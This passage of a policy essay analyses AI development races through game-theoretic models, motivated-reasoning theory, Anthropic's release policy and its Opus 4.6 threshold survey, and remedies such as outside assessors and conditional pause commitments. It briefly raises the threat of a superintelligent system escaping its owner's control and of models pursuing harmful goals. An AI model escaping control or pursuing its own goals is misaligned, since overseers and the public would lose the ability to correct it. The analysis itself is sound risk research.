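- 5/12, or about 42%, if every team knows every capability.

Ignorance helps here because a team can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. If it cut its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise by about 5 percentage points, for a gain of roughly 0.05. But it would also give up 0.1 in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.05, so the cut isn't worth making. Teams that can see each other's capabilities sometimes discover that they are almost level, and then the leader can keep very little safety and still win. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, it would run a 90% risk.

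Adding competitors usually makes disaster more likely. If five teams with no information compete under the same conditions, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the probability of disaster rises from 0 to 60%.

These figures show that a race can produce very dangerous decisions without anyone deceiving themselves. They are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure a real company's enmity or capability on these scales.

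### What later models changed

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, two states with performance levels k₁ and k₂ compete, and the first wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a performance lead of 0.3, a state wins about 57% of the time if m is 1 and about 95% of the time if m is 10. Armstrong and colleagues had in effect studied the extreme case, in which even the smallest lead guarantees victory.

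Allowing for luck changes the result about information. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may relax if they are far apart or cut safety drastically if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the calming effect is stronger, making public information safer than private information, unless races are highly decisive. Whether companies should reveal how capable their unreleased models are therefore depends partly on how much a small lead is worth, and people in the field disagree about that.

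They also let the loser affect safety. This fits AI better than assuming that only the winner does, since a company in second place can still build a dangerous model. The larger the loser's effect on safety compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) examined how the number of firms affects risk when each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm suffers in a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

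The numbers from the earlier release decision show how racing despite the risk can be rational. Suppose that only the first system to arrive matters, and that the developer will arrive first if it races. Success is worth 2 to the developer and disaster is worth −100. The risk of disaster is 5% from its own system and 4% from its rival's. Racing is worth 2 − 5 = −3, while holding back is worth −4 because the rival's system arrives instead. The developer therefore races, even with R set to 0, although it expects a loss either way.

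This works only if the developer's system replaces the rival's. If both companies' models are used, their risks roughly add together, and the developer avoids the full expected loss of 5 by holding back. "It will happen anyway" is therefore a much better argument about a single decisive system than about an ordinary product launch, where several companies' models are on sale at once.

Fudenberg and Koh also added time to their model. Two firms each advance their technology until they choose to stop for good, and the danger depends on the most advanced technology either has built. A firm that is level with its rival wants to continue as long as the percentage gain in profits from one more step exceeds the chance that the step ends them. In one example, the danger starts at a rate of 0.2 and grows steadily. Firms guaranteed an equal share of the market would stop when the rate reached 0.3,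 after 1 unit of time, while firms that compete for market share may continue until it reaches 0.8, after 3.5 units.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues past that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will follow. If they find out slowly enough, both may race forever. Two developers can thus start in something like a prisoner's dilemma, while the risk is low, and move into an assurance game as their technology becomes more dangerous. Observations about rivals' willingness to stop today, including Karnofsky's, may not hold for later models.

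These models all describe calculating firms or states, but in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), fear of falling behind also helped push human volunteers towards unsafe choices. The models differ in what they count as racing pressure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons a company might move too fast: impatience for rewards, the part of the danger that falls on others, and competition with rivals. The first two could lead an impatient company to move too fast even if it had no competitors.

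### Selfish motives and the careful developer

A developer may want to stay ahead for money or prestige. It may also believe that a careful developer has to lead because its rivals are worse. Amodei made this kind of argument in November 2026, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Companies make a similar case about less careful competitors at home.

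The motives are morally very different, but both raise R. An R of 6 has the same effect on the release decision whether it represents lost sales or fear of what a reckless rival would do with the lead. Replacing a greedy chief executive with a conscientious one could make a release more likely, if the new one fears the competition more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that thinks badly of its rivals has high enmity and so cuts its own safety further.

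A developer that races for everyone's sake has to meet a stricter standard, though. If it counts the world's interests when estimating the loss from falling behind, it should also count them when estimating the loss from a disaster. In the earlier example, the developer would lose 100 in a disaster and other people would lose 900, so a 5% risk means a total expected loss of 50. With an ordinary gain of 2, R would have to be more than 48 to justify release. If R comes entirely from making disaster less likely elsewhere, the developer's lead would have to cut the total risk from its rivals by more than 4.8 percentage points.

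A lead might improve safety in several ways. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the view that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, to study them and to use them as research assistants. A leader may also set standards that others copy. But to justify a release, the benefit has to come from that release, and many launches probably do little to make competitors safer. This reasoning also creates a problem when several companies use it, because they can't all be more careful than the rest, and each one's distrust gives the others a reason to hurry.

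### The objection that racing does not pay even for the racer

The arguments so far assume that racing benefits whoever does it, at least if others are racing. Some critics disagree. The researcher Katja Grace has argued in several posts that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma, as *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* acknowledges. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the main premises of people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and want to survive. It argues that these premises make it disastrous for states to race.

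If a state's enemies know that its project will leave them defenceless, they have a reason to attack before the project is finished. The state is unlikely to keep the project secret, because one that size uses a lot of energy, equipment and people. The enemies might hold off if they thought they could win the race themselves, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

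A state that avoids war still has to control what it builds. A system that could overpower the world's armies could also overpower its owner if it escaped control. It would probably have to improve very quickly to give anyone a decisive lead, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even if the state keeps control of the system, the few people who command it would hold enormous power. Katzke and Futerman think that liberal democracy might not survive this, even though the state was racing to defend it.

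They conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their example, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. It should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine. This requires much less trust than the earlier assurance game, because both holding back is worth much more here.

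Even so, they describe a case in which a frightened state would race. The United States thinks that developing superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will develop it. It considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it prefers the 10% risk. If a verified agreement cut the 20% to 5%, the United States would abstain, even if it feared both outcomes as much as before.

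*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly concludes that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Its model compares a complete pause with a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and includes the size of the winner's advantage over the loser. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that building AGI first would let a country dominate everyone else. If they are right, coming second would be less terrible than advocates of racing fear.

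The most common reply is that cooperation would fail even if everyone wanted it. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, thinks a treaty would be extremely unstable because a few months' lead could be decisive and "breakout" would be too easy. Even a state that preferred mutual restraint might race if it could not trust its rivals or detect their cheating in time. This argument supports racing only while verification remains poor, and it gives states a strong reason to improve verification.

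Another reply is that some opponent will race whatever happens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that racing may be warranted if this is certain. But they find such certainty implausible, and point out that a country can influence its opponent's choice and that its own racing makes the opponent more likely to race. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States pause AI research and development, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if China seems determined to race regardless. Amodei calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable. He and Lifland disagree partly about how hard safety is, because Lifland expects it to take many years and the American lead to be far shorter.

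The objection is also somewhat weaker when applied to companies rather than states. Governments are unlikely to launch a military attack on a company over a chatbot release, and executives may worry less about concentrated power if they would hold it. A company can also earn a great deal from being first for a few months, even if it never gains a decisive advantage over anyone. Loss of control would threaten companies as much as states, but it is relevant to only some release decisions. Racing may therefore be profitable for a company launching this year's model even if it is a mistake for a country seeking superintelligence.

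### When the error is about payoffs

If the critics are right, some developers that race are making a mistake without underestimating the risk. Suppose the developer that released for a gain of 8 against a risk of 5 thought falling behind would lose it 6, when it would really have lost only 1. Its true gain was then 3, less than the risk, and it should have held back. This is neither degraded judgment, since the developer estimated the risk correctly, nor a rational response to race incentives, since those were much weaker than it thought.

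The atomic bomb provides a historical example. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall Albert Einstein's later remark that if he had known the Germans would not succeed in building one, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". He regretted misjudging the race with Germany, and a better estimate of the bomb's dangers would not have corrected that mistake.

A developer in this position needs to know how far behind its rivals are, whether customers would leave during a delay, and what its rivals would do if it stopped. It can investigate some of this alone. For example, it can look at what it lost in earlier delays, and might find that it has been exaggerating the value of a few weeks' lead.

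Beliefs about what rivals will do are harder to correct, because acting on them can make them true. In the assurance game, two developers that each expect the other to race will both race, confirming both predictions. Neither would do better by holding alone, since it would get 0 instead of 1. To correct the error, each has to give the other a reason to expect restraint.

A developer that misjudges payoffs can also have its own reason to keep a binding release rule. If it tends to overestimate its losses when a competitor launches, the rule protects it from that mistake. But the people who wrote the rule could not yet know who the competitors would be or how close they would come, so they may have judged the competition no better.

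## The case that race incentives change what developers believe

A company that stands to gain from releasing a model has a reason to want the model to be safe. On a third view, this wish lowers the company's estimate of the risk, so race incentives help to produce the bad judgment.

In the release decision, a developer releases when B + R > qL. Until now, q (the risk it believes in) and R (what it avoids losing to rivals) could vary independently. On the third view, q falls as R rises. Suppose that each billion dollars the developer would lose by falling behind takes one percentage point off its estimate:

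q = 0.05 − 0.01R

With B = 2 and L = 100, the biased developer releases when 2 + R > 5 − R, or when R is above 1.5. A developer that kept its estimate at 5% would release only when R is above 3. If R is 2, both gain 4 by releasing, but the accurate developer expects a loss of 5 and holds back, while the biased one expects a loss of 3 and releases. Easing the race would then also make the estimate more accurate, provided that executives give up a convenient belief as easily as they adopt one.

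*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) comes close to this view. It suggests that people building powerful AI may be blind to the risks because of their own interests, or because they want to see their decisions as "the right thing to do". But it treats competition as a separate cause and doesn't estimate how much either affects the other.

### What people gain from denial

Ignoring a danger doesn't remove it, so it isn't obvious why anyone would benefit from doing so. The economist Roland Bénabou offers an answer in *Groupthink* (2013), where he models a group working on a joint project:

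1. Everyone sees the same news about the project, which is either good or bad.
2. If the news is bad, each person either accepts it or explains it away.
3. Those who accepted the bad news stop working on the project, and those who explained it away carry on.
4. While they wait for the outcome, people enjoy the prospect of success or dread failure.
5. The project succeeds or fails. Each person's result depends partly on their own work and partly on everyone else's.

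Denial gives people hope while they wait, but it also leads them to keep working on something they should have abandoned. Whether it spreads depends on how one person's denial affects the others. Some projects are still worth pursuing after bad news, such as ordinary mortgage lending in a mild recession. In these projects, colleagues who stay optimistic help everyone somewhat, which makes the bad news easier to face and gives each person less reason to deny it.

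Other projects, such as a bank's purchases of worthless securities, do real damage if people persist with them. Anyone who accepts the bad news must also accept that their colleagues are making things worse. This gives people a stronger reason to deny the news, so denial spreads. Bénabou calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle.

Some invented numbers show how it works. If everyone works on the project, each person gets 10 if it is sound and −10 if it is flawed. The news is good nine times in ten. A fifth of each person's result comes from their own work and the rest from other people's. Working costs 1, and the hope or dread felt while waiting is worth a quarter of the result a person expects. When the news is bad, each person faces these values:

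| | Others accept the news | Others deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings of a person who accepts it | 0 | −2 |
| Feelings of a person who denies it | 2.5 | 2 |
| Gain in feelings from denial | 2.5 | 4 |
| Cost of working by mistake | 3 | 3 |

The cost of 3 is the effort of 1 plus the 2 of damage that a person's own work does to them. If the others accept the news, they stop, so a realist has nothing to dread, and denial costs more than it is worth. If the others deny it, their work will cost each person 8, and a realist has to live with that prospect. Denial now improves a person's feelings by 4, which is worth the cost of 3. (The denier expects 8 instead of 10, because someone who always explains bad news away can't fully trust their own optimism.)

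Both columns describe the same person with the same evidence. Realists in a group of realists end up with 0 each and deniers in a group of deniers with −9 each, yet nobody in either group gains by changing their mind alone. Everyone saw the same news, so the deniers aren't copying colleagues who seem better informed. Bénabou also derives a version in which people avoid learning the news, as a company might do by putting off a test.

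### A company whose staff cannot leave the race

Bénabou expected collective denial mainly in groups whose members have few ways out and who work on new, complex technology that is usually profitable but carries a small chance of disaster. AI companies fit this description, although he was not writing about them. Researchers who resign still live in a world where their former employer and its rivals release powerful models. If researchers accept that the models are dangerous, they must also accept that many capable people are adding to the danger. Shares and professional reputations give them a further stake in the outcome. Enron employees held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never sold it, although they could have at nearly any time.

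The model predicts that denial in a hierarchy spreads mostly from managers to workers. Workers can lose their jobs because of a manager's mistakes, while a worker's mistakes do the manager little harm, so workers have more reason to share the manager's illusions than the manager has to share theirs. If this holds for AI developers, a chief executive's view of the risk matters even when others do the testing.

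In the model, a group also has its own reason to precommit. Before any news arrives, members would agree to protect dissenters, because this kind of denial makes them worse off on average. But once they have committed to the project and received bad news, they would prefer to silence anyone who reminds them of it, so they have to set up the protections early.

The best field evidence that Bénabou cites comes from the American housing bubble. Cheng and colleagues found that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than lawyers or analysts outside that business to buy a house at the peak, and slower to sell as prices fell. They were risking their own money, so they probably believed in the market they were promoting. Foote and colleagues found that analysts at the banks understood fairly well what a fall in prices would do to the securities, but thought a fall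 very unlikely. In the terms of the release decision, their estimate of L was about right and their estimate of q was much too low. But Bénabou acknowledged that no one had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market.

Later experiments support the idea that dread distorts what people see. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. Across five experiments with 1,714 participants, people were worse at recognizing the threatening patterns, especially when the images were ambiguous. Paying them more for accuracy helped only if extra effort could reduce the ambiguity. The bias disappeared when participants could only gain money.

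For a developer in a close race, a worrying test result resembles one of those threatening patterns, because acting on it means falling behind. The experiments therefore support a bias driven by fear of falling behind more than one driven by hope of larger profits. Like the stress experiments, though, they tested individuals rather than companies.

### Beliefs about rivals

A developer's belief that its safeguards are better than its rivals' is especially prone to this kind of bias, because it is flattering and hard to check. Karnofsky has written that it is very hard for Anthropic to know how good its competitors' safeguards are. In experiments Bénabou reviews, people who learned how they ranked in intelligence responded less to bad news than to good. The bias vanished when the experimenters assigned the ranks at random, which suggests people were protecting their self-image. A company founded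 to be careful has a similar motive to believe it ranks high on safety.

The belief that a rival is about to overtake is harder to explain as comforting denial, because it is unpleasant. It appeals to developers because it gives them an excuse to see a profitable release as a duty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they think they would otherwise fall behind a rival. Such officials might estimate that risk correctly and be wrong only about R, because they exaggerate what they would lose by waiting.

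An escape clause can reward both beliefs. Anthropic's pause commitment had a clause that excused the company when rivals lacked equal safeguards. Williams and Freund concluded that if Anthropic had kept the commitment and then used this clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its own model added little to the total risk, even if it added a lot. That argument is easier to make if the rivals look close and careless.

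Either belief may be true even though the developer benefits from holding it. Some company is the most careful, and leaders do get overtaken. But that benefit is a reason to ask for better evidence.

### How a release rule can cause the same bias

A release rule can create this kind of incentive even without a rival. Karnofsky felt pressure to find that Anthropic's models were below the thresholds that would trigger a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this perverse incentive as a reason for changing its policy, and they note that the incentive could have led to a misleading picture of the risk.

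Race incentives can change what developers believe without anyone lying. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, and an honest assessment detects this 70% of the time. A company that accepts the result of its first assessment will miss the crossing 30% of the time.

Now suppose that the company accepts a finding of "not crossed" but repeats the assessment whenever the finding is "crossed", and goes by the second result. If the two assessments are independent, it misses the crossing with probability

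0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51

If a pause would be so expensive that the company wants two confirmations, it will catch only about 34% of real crossings (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), because all three assessments must detect them. Making the rule's consequences harsher can therefore make the company less likely to apply it, because the company will want more checks first.

The extra checks have an honest purpose too, which is to reduce false alarms. If the assessment also wrongly flags safe models 30% of the time, repeating it once cuts that rate to 9%. A company that rechecks only bad news can sincerely call this thorough, but the process is biased because the company doesn't check good news equally hard.

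Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the month it replaced the old policy, shows how this might happen. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic reported the results in the system card, the technical report published with the model. Eleven said the model was unlikely to be able to replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools, three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible.

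Anthropic contacted all five people who had given the more worrying answers. It explained that several had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey, for example by doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks. After these conversations, it reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR warned that following up only with these five could have biased the result, since employees may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. One of the five never directly answered the question. The survey also introduced its most important question as being about capabilities "we don't expect to see", and its lowest answer option covered every probability below 50%, so someone who thought there was a 45% chance would have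 counted as evidence that the model was below the threshold.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from this model automating research was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without a credible report of such automation. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it without redactions.

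The incentive was weak here too. Crossing the threshold would mainly have required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals, and it decided to write a report to that standard anyway. According to Karnofsky, the findings that would really have hurt the company were that the model could give more advanced help with weapons or dramatically accelerate AI research. On weapons, Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that the case for ruling out the threshold was "less clear" than it would have liked. But in a trial with experts, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than its predecessor and still made critical errors. The survey is good evidence that a well-meaning company can collect evidence one-sidedly, but it doesn't show that the reason was what Anthropic stood to lose from a pause.

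### What insiders and outsiders say about the danger

If incentives lower estimates of risk, people who gain from AI releases should give lower estimates than similar people who don't. Public statements don't show this pattern. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several statements from company leaders. Amodei has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at 10–25%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

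In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he feared that developers had lost control of new models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, responded that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Peak's *The AI apocalypse warnings are getting louder*.

People outside these companies often give similar or lower figures:

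- In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts.
- In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40% of the respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more.
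- In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey that May and June, both experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050.

These questions cover different events and periods, so the numbers can't be compared directly. Who answers them matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a public event at Harvard where the median answer before the discussion was between 40% and 60%, probably because worried people were more likely to attend. Worried people may also be more likely to work at a company like Anthropic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which consulted 272 specialists, also cautions that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned.

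Knowledge is another possible explanation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried. Insiders may therefore give higher risk estimates than outsiders because they know more, but still give lower estimates than they would without a stake in the outcome. To detect this effect, researchers would need estimates from the same people before and after they acquired the stake.

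These statements also concern AI in general over many years, whereas q is the risk from one release. An executive can believe that AI has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe and that the company's next model adds almost nothing to that risk. One would expect bias to appear in beliefs about the next model, because admitting that it is dangerous might delay its launch, while admitting the general danger doesn't.

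### The objection from candour

Bénabou's theory still has trouble explaining the leaders' candour. If they were denying the danger to escape dread, we would not expect them to tell journalists that their work might kill everyone.

Race incentives alone explain this more simply. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen even without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that if a disaster would hurt every competitor equally, whoever caused it, a developer loses just as much from it by waiting as by going ahead. Releasing is then worth B − qL and holding back is worth −R − qL, so the developer releases whenever B + R is above zero, however large q is. It doesn't need to persuade itself that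 the risk is small. This works only if its own release adds nothing to the total danger, but a developer that believes this can admit the risk and still race.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* likewise concludes that safety failures come both from underestimating risk and from competition, which makes the risk more worth taking.

Musk's views are a further difficulty for Bénabou's theory. In Bénabou's model, a false belief harms a person less when their own actions make little difference to the outcome, so developers who think the disaster would happen without them should be especially prone to denial. Musk has given that reason for taking part, yet he openly calls AI a fundamental risk to civilization.

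One possible reply is that someone might state a 10% chance of doom without feeling much dread. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI company, that figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would board a plane with those odds. Another is that a leader might talk about the danger to impress regulators or attract cautious researchers.

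Each reply could be correct in a particular case. But if a low estimate counts as denial and a high one as empty talk or public relations, no estimate could count against the theory, and it explains nothing. A useful theory has to predict which beliefs will change and when. The most plausible version predicts that developers' beliefs about a particular model will be biased when the evidence is ambiguous and a launch depends on the answer, and that the bias will grow as rivals get closer. It makes no prediction about what executives say about AI in general.

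Three findings would count against this version of the argument. Reviewers with no stake in a launch, examining the same evidence without knowing whose model it was, might agree with the company's staff about as often when the staff judged a model safe as when they judged it dangerous. A company's estimates for similar models might stay the same after a rival took the lead, so q would not fall as R rises. Or staff might recheck reassuring results as often as alarming ones.

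Anthropic's 2026 policy revision offers another test. Karnofsky expected honest risk reports to become easier to write once an unwelcome finding no longer triggered a pause. If he was right about the old policy's effect, Anthropic should now be more willing than before to say that a model has crossed a threshold, given equally strong evidence. If it is not, the threat of a pause was probably not what held it back. Competition could still be the reason, since the revision did nothing to reduce it.

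## Which remedies work under each diagnosis

A developer releases a model when B + R > qL, where B is its ordinary gain, R is the loss it avoids by keeping up with rivals, q is the probability it assigns to a disaster, and L is its own loss if one happens. A remedy has to change one of these quantities or take the decision away from the developer.

### Promises and delays

A published rule that its author can revise adds a cost to releasing, the reputation the developer loses by breaking its word. Call this cost K, so that the developer releases when B + R − K > qL. With the earlier numbers (B = 2, L = 100 and a true risk of 5%), K has to exceed:

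- 1 to stop a developer that believes the risk is 1% and has no rivals to fear
- 3 to stop one that believes the true 5% but would lose 6 by falling behind
- 7 to stop one that believes 1% and would also lose 6.

A company can avoid much of the penalty for breaking its own release rule by amending the rule instead. An executive who has misjudged the risk will amend the rule in good faith and describe the change as a lesson learned. A company that is racing rationally can justify the change by pointing to its competitors, and many people will find that reasonable.

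If a developer has misjudged the risk, a fixed delay before release helps only if it includes further checks, such as more tests or a review by people outside the launch team. A delay gives a developer that is racing rationally no reason to hold back, and if that developer waits alone, its rivals use the time to catch up. If a law makes every competitor wait equally long, none of them falls behind by waiting.

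A delay before amending the rule gives other people time to react. If a developer had to announce a change 90 days before it took effect, employees and officials could object, and rivals that were holding back because of the old rule could reconsider. California's law lets a developer publish a change after making it, so it doesn't guarantee this warning.

### Why a developer with perfect judgment might bind itself

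An agent that never misjudges anything can still gain by giving up its freedom to choose. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. People build there anyway because they can see that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them with dams and levees. If the government could bind itself never to build flood defences, people wouldn't build there. It needs this commitment because people can foresee its later choice, not because it misjudges floods or costs.

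The same thing can happen inside an AI company. Suppose a product team can build safeguards early, which would cost the company 1 and cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. With B = 2 and R = 6, releasing the model is worth 3 to the company without the safeguards (8 − 5) and 6.5 with them (8 − 1 − 0.5). If the team skips them to save itself the work, the company will still prefer releasing the finished model (worth 3) to holding it back (worth 0). The team knows this and ignores any threat to stop the launch. A rule that the company can't break makes the threat credible, so the team builds the safeguards and the company is 3.5 better off.

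Thomas Schelling had made a similar point about bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house that is worth $16,000 to its owner. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price is above $16,000. The owner then has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by making one of their own options worse, but only because the owner learned of the bet before settling on a price.

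For a developer in a race, the value of self-binding depends on how its rivals respond. In the earlier assurance game, a rival gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if it races alone, so a developer that visibly binds itself first can expect the rival to follow. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival gets 4 by racing alone, so it races, and the developer either loses the lead or abandons its rule once it sees the rival racing.

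Amodei believes that rivals do respond. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the game, losing recruits and customers would lower the payoff of 4 that a rival gets by racing alone, and a loss of more than 1 would make it prefer joint restraint. This could work without any agreement, but it probably works best for practices that rivals can adopt without giving up much, unlike a long pause. Amodei also concedes that a leading company has more influence over the others but speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

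### An assessor from outside the company

The most direct remedy for poor judgment under pressure is to have an independent assessor decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This does little on its own about race incentives, because a developer that is racing rationally has a reason to look for a more lenient assessor or leave the scheme if the finding is binding. Someone other than the developer therefore has to choose the assessor and enforce the finding.

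An assessor can also watch for cheating, which makes agreements between rivals easier. This is part of the plan in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. Its three steps are:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
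3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

The evaluators would check that a company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could challenge an overly hopeful reading of a test result and could also assure competitors that the company had stopped a training run. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. That is feasible for a company in a race because letting evaluators in doesn't oblige it to hold anything back.

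### How "I hold if you hold" changes the game

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back as long as named others do too. It can work even in the prisoner's dilemma, where each developer gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 4 by racing alone and 0 by holding back alone.

Suppose each developer can either race or make a binding promise to hold back if the other makes the same promise. If both promise, each gets a payoff of 3. Otherwise both race and each gets 1, because a lone promise doesn't take effect. Promising therefore never leaves a developer worse off than racing, even if it doesn't trust the other. Neither developer can gain any longer by racing while the other holds back, because the promise only binds a developer when both have made it.

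This assumes that each developer sees at once what the other is doing. Suppose instead that a developer can promise and then race in secret. Let the payoffs arrive monthly, and let δ be the probability that the race continues from one month to the next. If the rival discovers the breach after d months, the cheat gets 4 a month until then and 1 a month afterwards. The average totals are:

- 3 / (1 − δ) for keeping the promise
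- (4 − 3δᵈ) / (1 − δ) for breaking it at the start.

Keeping the promise is therefore better when

δᵈ > 1/3

The left-hand side is the probability that the race is still going when the breach is discovered. If each month has a 10% chance of being the last, the rival has ten months to discover a breach before cheating becomes worthwhile. At 50%, it has only one month. An agreement that would hold while the decisive advance seems years away may therefore collapse when the advance seems close, unless detection improves. The formula also overstates how well detection deters cheating, because it assumes that a secret lead loses all its value once discovered.

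Anthropic has made a loose statement of this kind. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that the company's Anthropic Institute wrote that it expected the company "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The Institute wanted well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check one another. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. A pause probably needs all of these conditions, but a long list also gives a reluctant company many reasons to keep going. The Institute also stated only an expectation that Anthropic would pause, which is weaker than a promise.

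### A model of voluntary commitments with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) stud​ies whether such promises would spread through a population of developers. In its model, developers race in pairs for a large prize. A careful developer pays for precautions at every step. One that skips them works 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but if it wins, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

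Two careless developers finish sooner than two careful ones, so as a pair they do better if the disaster risk is low enough. If careless developers are s times as fast as careful ones and the risk is x, that happens when s(1 − x) > 1. When s is 1.5, this means a risk below 33%. At the same speed, careful behavior spreads without intervention if the risk is above about 78%. Between those figures, developers would be better off if they were all careful, but carelessness spreads because a careless developer beats a careful one to the prize.

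Han and colleagues then let each pair agree beforehand to be careful. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and anyone who breaks it suffers a penalty that slows its work. Either the partner imposes the penalty, at some cost to its own speed, or an outside institution does. Developers who refuse to agree face no penalty. With penalties imposed by partners, there are five strategies:

- accept, keep the agreement and punish cheats
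- accept and keep the agreement, but leave punishment to others
- accept and cheat
- refuse and be careless
- refuse but be careful anyway.

Developers using either of the first two strategies are careless with a partner who refuses, so, as in the two-developer game above, nobody gains an easy lead by refusing.

The population consists of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever does well and occasionally try something new. At low risk, developers who openly refused agreements and were careless came to dominate. In the lower part of the middle range, those who kept agreements and punished cheats dominated. At higher risks, those who were careful without any agreement dominated. Developers mostly ended up doing what was best for them as a group.

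Punishing every careless developer, whether or not they had made an agreement, worked less well. When punishment was effective and burdened the punisher little, it suppressed risk-taking even when the risk was low and developers benefited from taking it. When punishment was less efficient, a lot of carelessness remained at middling levels of risk. Voluntary agreements reduced this carelessness, although some developers still cheated. Penalties from an outside institution gave similar results.

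The model supports conditional commitments as a remedy for race incentives, but it includes only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster also harmed the public, carelessness would be acceptable over a smaller range of risk levels or not at all. Developers in the model also learn by copying success, which is a poor way to learn about a catastrophe that has never happened. If they relied on their own estimates instead, a developer that mistook a 60% risk for 30% would refuse to commit and race openly, and nobody would punish it under the voluntary scheme.

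### Agreements among developers who are all wrong

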